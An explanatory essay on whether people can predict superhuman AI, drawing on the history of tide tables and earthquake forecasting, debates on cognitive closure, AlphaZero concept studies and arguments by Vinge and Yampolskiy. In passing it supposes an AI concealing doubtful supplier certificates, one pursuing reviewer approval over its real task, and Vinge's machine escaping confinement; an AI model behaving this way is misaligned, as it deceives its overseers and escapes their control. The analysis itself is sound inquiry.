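# Can humans understand nature's causes well enough to predict how superhuman AI would behave?

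## What it would mean to predict a superhuman AI

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms the best humans. Some are narrow, such as a chess program that beats every living player but can only play chess. By 2025, narrow systems also outperformed the best humans at Go, poker and drone racing, and the list has grown since. A general superhuman AI, which many writers call a superintelligence, would outperform the best people across nearly all intellectual work, from mathematics to running a business. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) argued against building one. As of October 2026, nobody has one to study.

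Anyone who wants to know how a superhuman AI would act therefore has to work it out beforehand. Aguirre worries that people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict, and trial and error is a poor way to learn about a machine that outthinks everyone. Whether people can predict its behaviour depends partly on how well they can understand causes. It also depends on whether greater intelligence tends to make an agent kinder. If it did, people could predict much of the machine's behaviour without knowing anything else about it.

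### Explaining and predicting

For a while, many philosophers of science treated understanding a thing and predicting it as the same achievement. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a deduction of an event from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can deduce a cannonball's path from Newton's mechanics and the way the gunner fired the cannon. A deduction made after the shot explains the path, and the same deduction made beforehand would have predicted it.

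The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, describes how this "symmetry thesis" lost nearly all its defenders within twenty years. A falling barometer, for example, predicts rain without explaining it. Critics said that evolutionary biology explains a great deal but predicts little. Yet the statistician Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complained that researchers in many disciplines still assume a model that explains well must also predict well.

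Tide tables show how far prediction can get without a sound explanation. *A Study in the Development of Primitive and Modern Tide Tables* (Hughes, 2005) reports that people gauged the tides by the position of the Moon for more than a thousand years. The English monk Bede reported in 725 that the sea rises and falls 684 times in twelve lunar months, whereas two tides per solar day would have made 708, and he knew that the tide's delay behind the Moon differs from harbour to harbour. *Tidal science before and after Newton* (Woodworth, 2023) describes a thirteenth-century table for London Bridge that put high water 3 hours and 48 minutes after the Moon's passage overhead at new and full Moon, and added 48 minutes for each day after that. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, combined two short runs of observations on the Thames with what he knew of the orbits of the Moon and Sun to produce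 tables for 1683 to 1688. His *A Correct Tide Table* listed the high waters at London Bridge for every day of 1684.

During this period, most explanations of the tides were wrong. Bede suggested that the Moon blows on the water. Galileo thought the oceans slosh as the Earth rotates and orbits the Sun, which would produce one high tide a day instead of two. The Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher proposed that nitrous vapours from the Moon push the sea through underground passages. Johannes Kepler came closer by proposing that the Moon pulls on the water with a force like magnetism, but nobody had a theory that worked until Isaac Newton published his account of gravity in 1687, four years after Flamsteed's tables came into use.

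Seismologists have long known that earthquakes happen when stress builds up gradually in the Earth's crust and a fault suddenly releases it. Yet the United States Geological Survey states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, where a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) explains that earthquakes are hard to predict because many of the important quantities lie deep underground, where nobody can measure them well. Small changes there can also lead to large changes in seismic activity, and faults behave unpredictably even in the laboratory.

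Seismologists can forecast the probability of an earthquake in a region over a given period. For example, they might give a 20% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in Southern California within thirty years. Knowing the mechanism helps with these forecasts less than one would hope. Mousavi and colleagues note that purely statistical models based on the pattern of past earthquakes often do better than models based on the physics of friction and stress, because the physical models require details about the fault that are rarely available.

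The best-known attempt at something more precise concerned Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas fault in California. Six moderate earthquakes had struck there from 1857 to 1966, at seemingly regular intervals averaging 22 years. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, predicted with 95% confidence that the next would come before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993) records that this was the first earthquake prediction the American national evaluation council approved. No such earthquake came by the deadline, and a USGS paper, *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994), conceded that the 95% figure now looked over-simplified. A magnitude 6 earthquake did strike in 2004, but Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic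 Earthquakes*, declined to count it as a late success, because it differed in character from the predicted one and a simple chance model would have led people to expect it anyway.

### Why deep causes matter

A deep cause is the mechanism beneath a regularity, as gravity is for the pattern in a tide table. People can make predictions without knowing the deep cause as long as conditions stay the same. A London tide table works if next year's Moon and Thames resemble last year's. But a regularity alone doesn't show where it will stop holding when conditions change. For example, holding down a barometer's needle with a finger doesn't change the weather, so the reading no longer predicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives Hempel's example of the extreme case, a generalisation that is merely accidental. If every member of a certain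 school board in 1964 happened to be bald, that generalisation would be true but wouldn't help predict whether the next member would be bald.

Woodworth relates that eighteenth-century mariners from north-western Europe described any tide by two numbers, its range and its delay behind the Moon. These are enough on coasts with two nearly equal tides a day, but the mariners applied the same description around the world. On the Queensland coast, one tide can be much higher than the next, which puzzled James Cook and helped cause the near-sinking of his ship, the *Endeavour*, in June 1770. The Gulf of Tonkin has only one tide a day, as an East India Company man had already reported in 1678.

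Newton's theory covered both oddities by 1687. It showed that successive tides become unequal when the Moon and Sun are north or south of the equator. Someone reasoning from this mechanism would at least have known to look out for unequal tides in unfamiliar waters, while someone relying on the records from Brest or Liverpool would have had no warning. This fits Douglas's proposal that explanations are tools for producing new predictions, including predictions about cases nobody has yet observed.

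The first reliable public tide tables for Liverpool, from around 1770, combined Newtonian theory, in a form the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had worked out, with four years of measurements by the local dockmaster. Without the measurements, nobody could have predicted the time of high water there.

A superhuman AI would be just this kind of change in conditions. People have only observed AI systems below that level, mostly in situations that people set up and could check. A forecaster who has only that record to go on is in Cook's position.

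### Actions, outcomes and tendencies

The question "Can we predict it?" is too loose, because it could refer to predicting at least three different things. Suppose a company hands its purchasing over to an AI that tracks inventory, asks suppliers for quotes, haggles and places orders.

Predicting a superhuman AI's *actions* means saying which step it will take next, such as writing to a particular supplier in Rotterdam on Tuesday morning and offering 4% below the list price. Predicting the *outcome* means saying where its steps will end, for instance with full shelves in December and a smaller bill than last year's. Predicting its *tendencies* means saying how often it will behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, such as how often it will place an order and tell nobody when the price is excellent and the supplier's safety certificate looks doubtful.

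The manager may be able to predict one of these without the others. She may be quite sure about the bill but have no idea which supplier comes next, since if she knew that, she could do the buying herself. She may also be right about the bill but badly wrong about the certificates, which could be where the savings come from.

Knowing a system's tendency is not enough to predict what it will do in a particular case. If the system hides a doubtful certificate in one order out of a thousand and places 50,000 orders a year, the manager should expect about fifty bad orders but cannot say which ones they will be. Seismologists similarly can estimate how often earthquakes will happen but not when the next one will. This kind of knowledge is good enough for setting insurance premiums. Whether it is good enough for running the company depends on how much damage the worst of the fifty orders could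 do.

A measured tendency is itself only a regularity. The manager's figure of one in a thousand may come from a trial period with small orders and a human checking each invoice. If she raises the spending limit, drops the checks, or switches to a more capable model, the figure may not hold. To know whether it will, she would need to know what produced it.

### How a language model comes about

Predicting how a superhuman AI would behave is hard because of how people make AI systems. A programmer writes the instructions for ordinary software, and can look for the faulty line when something goes wrong. Nobody writes a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, this way.

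AI developers start with a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. They give it a stretch of text and have it assign probabilities to what comes next. A score measures how much probability it gave to the right continuation. A training program then calculates which small changes to the weights would improve the score, makes them, and moves on to the next stretch, until it has covered a large fraction of all the good writing that exists. In later rounds, the developers reward answers that people rate highly or that solve a given problem. Aguirre estimates that training the leading models of early 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break, they would need roughly a billion years to do that many.

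A model's makers know the training procedure well, since they chose the text, the score and the rule for changing the weights, but this doesn't tell them how the resulting mechanism works. Reading the weights one by one is about as useful as looking at a brain to find out what a person thinks. The makers can be surprised even by what the model is able to do. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learned to generate text and picked up many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Aguirre's explanation is that the text contains the results of many different tasks, so predicting it well requires learning to do them.

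A purchasing AI would have a second component, the code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects, and adapts its next actions to what it observes. It describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that prepares the model's instructions, connects it to outside tools and keeps the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing going. People can read this code, so the manager can learn from it that the system has permission to send orders and how it sends them, but which orders it sends depends on the weights.

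In this respect a developer today is roughly where Flamsteed was in 1683, with a record of behaviour, some rules that fit it, and no settled theory of why they fit. Flamsteed had the advantage that the sea stayed the same, whereas developers replace their models every few months. The earthquake case also suggests that a person might have a theory of a system's inner mechanism and still be unable to predict its next action.

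### Goals and benevolence

Much of the argument about superhuman AI concerns what it would want. Here, an agent wants whatever its choices consistently steer towards, whether or not it has feelings. A *final goal* is something it wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means to something else. For example, a shopkeeper wants low prices from her suppliers in order to make a profit, and she probably wants the profit for something else, such as her children's education.

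Systems with very different final goals can behave the same way for a long time. For example, one purchasing system might have the good of the company as its final goal, and another a high rating from whoever reviews its work. Both buy at low prices and file tidy reports. As long as the reviewer is thorough, nobody can tell them apart by watching what they do. The two systems start to behave differently when the reviewer can no longer follow the reports.

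The makers also can't simply decide which of the two they have. A system's goal may match its training score, as winning does for a Go program, or a user may supply the goal for a particular task. According to Aguirre, a system can also form its own goals that relate only very indirectly to its training, and identifying them from the outside is enormously difficult.

*Benevolence* means a settled disposition to promote the good of others. A fraudster may reason well about morality without having it. Aguirre similarly distinguishes a system that regularly acts as people want from one that genuinely cares about what they want, and compares the first to an employee who follows every order but has no commitment to the firm. Genuine care, in his sense, doesn't require emotion or sentience, but people must have strong enough reason to rely on the system to bet their lives on it. To call an AI benevolent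 in this sense is to predict how it will tend to act, including in situations nobody has tested. Good conduct so far is evidence for that prediction, but like a tide table, it shows a pattern without explaining the cause.

### What the disagreements are about

People who disagree about whether anyone can foresee the behaviour of a superhuman AI are usually disagreeing about one of three things.

One question is whether nature has causes that humans can never understand. Some philosophers think the human mind is built in a way that prevents it from forming the concepts needed to grasp certain truths, a condition they call cognitive closure. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees. He thinks people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. Relevant evidence includes where human understanding has reached its limits and how far ahead anyone can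 forecast a complicated system whose laws are already known.

People also disagree about whether a less intelligent mind can predict a more intelligent one. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge claimed that the future beyond superhuman AI is unknowable, while others hold that people could foresee the results such an AI would bring about even where they could not foresee its actions. The relevant questions are how well people can predict and explain current AI systems, whether this gets harder as the systems become more capable, and how earlier predictions about advanced AI have turned out.

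The last dispute is over whether intelligence leads to benevolence. Those who doubt it often appeal to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Others expect a better reasoner to recognize what is right and act on it. Nobody can run the decisive test without a superhuman AI, but researchers can measure whether today's more capable models treat people better than less capable ones do, and whether they still do so when they could gain by behaving badly.

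## Whether some causes in nature are beyond human understanding

Gravity was the deep cause behind the tide tables, but Isaac Newton never claimed to know what causes gravity. His law gives the strength of the pull between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. It doesn't explain how the Moon can move water nearly 400,000 kilometres away with nothing in between to pass the pull along. Newton may have left a gap for later scientists to fill, but some philosophers think he had reached a limit on what a human mind can understand.

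### Newton's missing cause

The linguist Noam Chomsky has built much of his case for such limits on this episode. His article *The Mysteries of Nature* (2009) starts from the "mechanical philosophy" of the seventeenth century, which held that the world is a machine whose parts move each other by touching, like the gears of a clock. This view was attractive because people can understand machines. Galileo thought he understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that did the same, and he rejected the traditional theories of the tides because nobody could build a device that worked as they described. By that standard, the Moon pulling on the sea across empty space could not count as an explanation.

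Newton shared the standard, but his own theory failed to meet it. He called the idea that one body could act on another at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz, two leading scientists of the day, attacked him for relying on it. But his law worked, and Newton answered that he proposed no hypotheses about the cause. It was enough, he said, that gravity exists and follows laws that account for the motions of the heavenly bodies and the sea. He kept looking for a cause until the end of his life and didn't find one.

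The Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded that humans would never discover nature's ultimate causes. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that science can trace many events back to a few general causes, such as gravity and elasticity, but that the "ultimate springs and principles" behind these are closed to human enquiry. His reason applies to every cause. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball arrive and the second leave, but we never see what makes the second ball move. We expect it to move only because of past experience. *The Mysteries of Nature* quotes Hume's praise of Newton for returning nature's ultimate secrets to "that obscurity, in which they ever did and ever will remain".

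In Chomsky's reading, scientists lowered their goal from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. A student can follow every step of a calculation with Newton's law of gravity without knowing how one mass pulls on another. Chomsky thinks that nobody solved this mystery and that physicists simply got used to it. By 1927, the philosopher Bertrand Russell could write that qualms about action at a distance were little more than a prejudice.

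One objection is that physicists did get further. In Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, from 1915, mass curves space and time, and changes in gravity spread at the speed of light instead of acting across a distance at once. This removed what Newton found absurd. Chomsky could answer that curved spacetime is no easier to picture than a pull across empty space, and he does say that later physics brought in further "absurdities". But then he must mean a very demanding kind of understanding, in which people grasp how nature works the way they grasp how a clock works. Physicists gave up that kind of understanding without losing any predictions, and their tide tables got better.

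### Problems and mysteries

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) separates problems, which lie within the reach of human minds, from mysteries, which don't. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. A rat will never learn to get through a maze by turning at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no concept of a prime number. People find primes easy, but they need instruments to navigate as ants and bees do. Chomsky expects that a mind with a different structure might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we can't see the answers.

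Chomsky argues from biology that there must be mysteries for humans. The genes that let an embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and an embryo without such constraints would turn into a shapeless blob. He thinks minds are similar. People can learn from limited evidence only because their minds are disposed to consider a few of the countless hypotheses that would fit it, and the same disposition might rule out the true one. He regards the existence of such limits as a truism for anyone who accepts that humans are animals.

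The argument makes it plausible that limits exist, but it doesn't show where they are. We know which concept the rat lacks because we have it ourselves, but nobody can check humans in the same way. *The Mysteries of Nature* records past guesses about the limits that were wrong. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that the number and nature of the elements was an unsolvable problem. In the 1920s, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist dismissed talk about the real nature of chemical bonds as metaphysical "twaddle", and within about a decade Linus Pauling had explained the bonds with quantum theory. Chomsky draws a different lesson from this story, which is that chemists could not have reduced their subject to the physics of 1920 because that physics was wrong. The two fields came together only after physicists had rebuilt theirs. On either reading, a scientist's conviction that something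 was unknowable was weak evidence that it was.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans can't understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. To understand the explanation, people would need a concept of that property, and he considers how they might form one. Through introspection they can learn about their experiences but not about brain tissue. When they look at a brain, by eye or with a scanner, they see cells and currents arranged in space, but no experiences. McGinn thinks that scientists can't infer the property either, because the concepts they introduce to explain observations of matter are always of the same general kind as the observations. He concludes that the property exists but humans can't form a concept of it, a limitation known as cognitive closure.

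The step about inference is the most doubtful. Newton explained the observed motions of matter by introducing a force unlike anything observed in colliding bodies. If people could arrive at one "inconceivable" concept this way, it's hard to see how McGinn can be sure they won't arrive at another.

McGinn does not think the property closed to human understanding is magical. In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), he describes the mysteries of nature as facts of human psychology and adds that a mind has an anatomy just as a body does. He also says that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us, which could easily mean something much weaker than closure. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that causal explanations are always incomplete, since a complete one would require a being who knew every variable and condition involved. By this measure nobody completely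 understands a zipper, even though zippers are not mysterious.

### How people judge their own understanding

Most people also understand zippers less well than they think. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in experiments in 2002. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

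Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, and facts such as national capitals. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, and may feel they understand the speaker once they know that.

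These experiments show that people overestimate what they understand. They aren't evidence for Chomsky and McGinn, because they don't show that any cause is beyond human understanding. The participants could all have learned how a zipper works, and they read an explanation of it before the session ended. But the experiments do show that feeling that one understands something is poor evidence that one does. A manager who uses her purchasing AI every day, for example, is likely to overestimate how well she knows why it chooses one supplier over another. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that this overconfidence may grow as people get answers more easily from search engines and AI, since they may mistake what they can look up for what they know.

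### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch rejects the idea that nature contains mysteries humans cannot understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argued that people are universal explainers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to defend this claim in the interview *David Deutsch*.

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A laptop is universal in this sense, so with enough storage it can do whatever a supercomputer does, only more slowly. Deutsch says that the brain is universal too, so no alien or machine could run a program that a human brain is inherently unable to run. Hardware differs only in speed and memory, and people can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

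The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that our brains may be unsuited to grasping some truths, just as apes' brains are unsuited to grasping quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special piece of brain needed to grasp them could only be computing hardware, which takes in signals and sends out others. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so anyone who lacked the natural part could use the device instead. He concludes that humans could in principle understand anything an artificial general intelligence could, even if a superhuman AI thought much faster and remembered much more.

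In a direct reply to Deutsch, Chomsky grants that the search for better explanations may be infinite, but argues that it could still have limits, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

The analogy is weak because an English speaker can learn Greek. Deutsch's argument is about the important question of whether a mind can acquire what it lacks.

That argument also has a gap, because a laptop has universal hardware and understands nothing. The brain's universality shows at most that some program would let it understand everything, not that people have that program or could get it. Deutsch himself guesses that someone could in principle give an ape a human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, apes already have the hardware to understand quantum mechanics, but they still don't understand it. Chomsky and McGinn can say that humans are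 in the same position with some other subject.

Deutsch therefore also needs a claim about software, that a mind able to create explanations at all can create any explanation. When Patel asked Deutsch what could falsify his view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch said that no experiment could. He argues that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians can do this for undecidable questions, because they can prove that no procedure will answer them. Merely suggesting that some things may be beyond us explains nothing, and one could suggest it about anything. The demand for an explanation is fair, and McGinn at least tries to meet it for consciousness, whereas Chomsky gives a general reason to expect limits without saying why any particular thing should lie beyond them.

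### Memory, speed and following the steps

Unlike a strictly universal computer, a brain has limited memory. If a theory were too large for anyone to hold enough of it in mind at once, this lack of memory would have the same effect as an inability to grasp the concept. Deutsch accepts that time and memory restrict what people can do. For example, finding the shortest route through some long lists of cities would take anyone longer than the age of the universe. He argues only that such limits differ from an inability to grasp a concept, and that people can push them back with better equipment, as they always have with pencil and paper.

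Between 21% and 24% of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, unless they had brain damage, they could learn the subject, although they might first have to learn much of the culture around it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which he took as evidence of differences in the brain's hardware. Deutsch answered that some unknown feature of the twins might lead their parents to treat them alike. He had no evidence for such a feature, and Patel wasn't persuaded.

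Deutsch's position on closure doesn't depend on the outcome of that exchange. Even if people differ greatly in ability from birth, a truth isn't closed to humanity as long as somebody can grasp it. But "humans can understand this" might then mean that a few specialists can, after years of work.

Understanding also takes more than carrying out a computation. A clerk with a rulebook and unlimited paper and time could work through every step of a superhuman AI's reasoning by hand. She would get the AI's answer but might have no idea what it meant. To understand it, she would have to see why it holds, connect it to other things she knows and be able to use it in a new case. Deutsch's remedy would be to add hardware to the clerk's own thinking instead of giving her a longer rulebook. Perhaps she would understand the answer then, but nobody has built that hardware yet.

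### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a small test of whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network, although the program never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

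AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of internal numbers. The program then searches ahead and chooses one line of play over the alternatives. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind such a choice corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers, written as a vector *v*. They required the concept to be at least as present in the chosen line as in a rejected one. This meant that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the internal numbers on the chosen and rejected lines. Among the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps irrelevant numbers out.

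This produced many candidate concepts, but some were already familiar and others fitted only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

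Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. One player went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's calculations and 24 of 51 afterward. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

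In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour helps White, though it looks like a waste of time, because the pawn's advance weakens the black king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

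These results are weak evidence against the idea that people can never understand what a superhuman system has discovered. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They also note that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. The human part of the study had no comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, which would have helped to rule this out. The researchers also selected concepts that a weaker network could learn and that a single direction could represent. This selection could easily have removed any concept that humans can't understand before a grandmaster saw it.

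It is also unclear how much the players understood. They learned each concept from examples, as chess students often do, rather than from a description in words, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the examples have in common. Even after the lesson, the players failed to find AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult positions and the players had limited time, but these were some of the best players alive. Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another. Partly understanding an idea didn't reliably enable them to predict AlphaZero's next move.

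### Checking a proof without understanding it

In mathematics, people can now confirm that a machine's result is true before anyone understands it. Somebody writes each step of the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks that the step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. This checking doesn't require understanding what the theorem is about or why it matters.

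On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro. The claims listed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

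Much of this remains unverified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version in Lean. By the day after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. The October release was formalized less thoroughly than one in August, when OpenAI published ten results by its Astra model and, according to Quartz (2026), formalized every step. No independent group has yet confirmed the October claims as a whole.

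A complete Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. People also have to check that the formal statement matches the original question, because a correct proof of the wrong theorem can still pass Lean's check. They then have to work out why the theorem is true. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the mathematicians who advised OpenAI said that publication was the start of a process and that people need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences for this purpose.

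None of this is evidence of closure. Nobody could have absorbed hundreds of research papers in a day, and Deutsch would expect mathematicians to understand them eventually. The manuscripts do show that people can trust a result without understanding it. Mathematicians can do this because they agree on what counts as a proof. The manager has no equivalent of Lean to certify that a purchasing plan is good for the company or fair to its suppliers.

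### What the two views imply for prediction

Suppose that Chomsky and McGinn are right, and that a superhuman AI acts on reasons people can never grasp. People might still predict its behaviour in familiar situations by finding reliable patterns in it, just as Newton's followers calculated the tides without knowing what gravity was. But they couldn't tell from a pattern alone where it would stop holding, so they would find it harder to predict what the AI would do in new situations.

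If Deutsch is right, people could understand any thought the AI has. He doesn't claim that this would let them predict it. He told Patel that if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, people could write it down and understand its properties but not work out its values. They would then understand the law without being able to predict everything that follows from it.

Understanding can also come too late to be useful. Mathematicians usually need months or years to review a major result, but the model behind the October manuscripts produced one in the equivalent of about three hours. If a purchasing AI has an idea in the morning and places the order by noon, experts who need months to understand the idea can't help the manager in time.

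## The view that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

Even if David Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand anything a superhuman AI thinks, they might still be unable to predict what it will do. Several writers argue that such prediction is impossible. Their arguments are based on an analogy with animals, the definition of superintelligence, the growth of knowledge, and the theory of computation. Each argument proves something, but usually less than its stated conclusion.

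### Vinge's wall across the future

The boldest claim comes from Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an article for a NASA symposium. He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He called this event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers, he reported, already felt an "opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what came afterwards. He didn't lay out his reasoning as premises, but it amounts to this:

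1. People will create minds that exceed their own by as much as their own exceed those of other animals.
2. Those minds will then determine what happens.
3. An animal cannot understand what a far more intelligent being does.
4. Therefore, people cannot know what will happen once such minds exist.

Vinge meant that these minds would differ from ours in more than speed. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight, and he thought the step from people to "strong superhumanity" would be similar. He still held this view in a 2008 interview, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, where he said a goldfish couldn't understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

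The third premise is about understanding, but the conclusion is about knowing what will happen, and an animal can know some of what will happen without understanding why. In an email debate with Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and that some of those humans would have tried to catch them. Lice and cockroaches do well living alongside people. None of these insects understands anything about human society, but their instincts fit the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them.

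The debate followed a written exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson records that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that 13 did. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes two of their replies at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

In one reply, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed things he thought people could predict. He thought a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. A superintelligence's makers could also influence its values, and it would have the power to rearrange the world to fit them, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly how the world would end up. In the other reply, the physicist Michael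 Nielsen called it ridiculous to claim that people can't make useful predictions about a world run by AI. He said they can at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities.

Bostrom's predictions rest on uncertain assumptions. The one about space assumes that the AI wants to expand, and the one about values assumes that its makers succeed in giving it the values they intend. But Vinge's conclusion, taken literally, is that people can know nothing about what follows. A single well-founded prediction would refute that, and Nielsen's exclusions are enough. Vinge himself predicted that a superhuman machine would talk its way out of confinement, refuse to be a tool, and speed up technological progress. He even hoped that people could set the initial conditions so that things turned out less badly, which would make no sense if they had no idea how those conditions would affect the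 outcome.

During the 1998 debate, Vinge restated his claim, saying that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson complained that this meant little more than expecting big changes. The new claim is much easier to believe than the original, but it doesn't rule out any particular prediction. It fits the novelists' experience well enough. A novelist has to say what a character does next and why. Even when a novelist can't do this for a superhuman character, someone may still be able to predict whether the character will try to stay alive.

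### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's own claim is narrower, and he offers a proof of it. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
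2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

If every step is valid, the proof shows only that a person can't predict all of the AI's decisions correctly. It doesn't rule out predicting the AI's tendencies or the outcomes of its actions. A manager could correctly predict 99 of her purchasing AI's next 100 orders without being as smart as the AI, since the order she missed might be the one that saved the company. Yampolskiy accepts this limit, writing that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome with some statistical certainty.

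It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be able to make them herself. If the purchasing AI posted a list every evening of the next day's orders, and always kept to it, the manager could predict every order by reading the list, even though she could never have drawn it up herself. People will rarely have such a list, but the example shows that a prediction can rest on information about a system instead of on intelligence equal to the system's. To exclude such cases, Yampolskiy would have to add that the predictor knows only the AI's goal and its situation. That condition would make the argument much more convincing but also much less general.

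Some versions include conditions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment that a person could predict a chess program's exact moves by working through its calculations with pencil and paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A second copy of the program could do it quickly, but that would be machine aid, so the principle still holds as a claim about human minds. That restriction may not matter to a manager who only wants to know what her AI is about to do.

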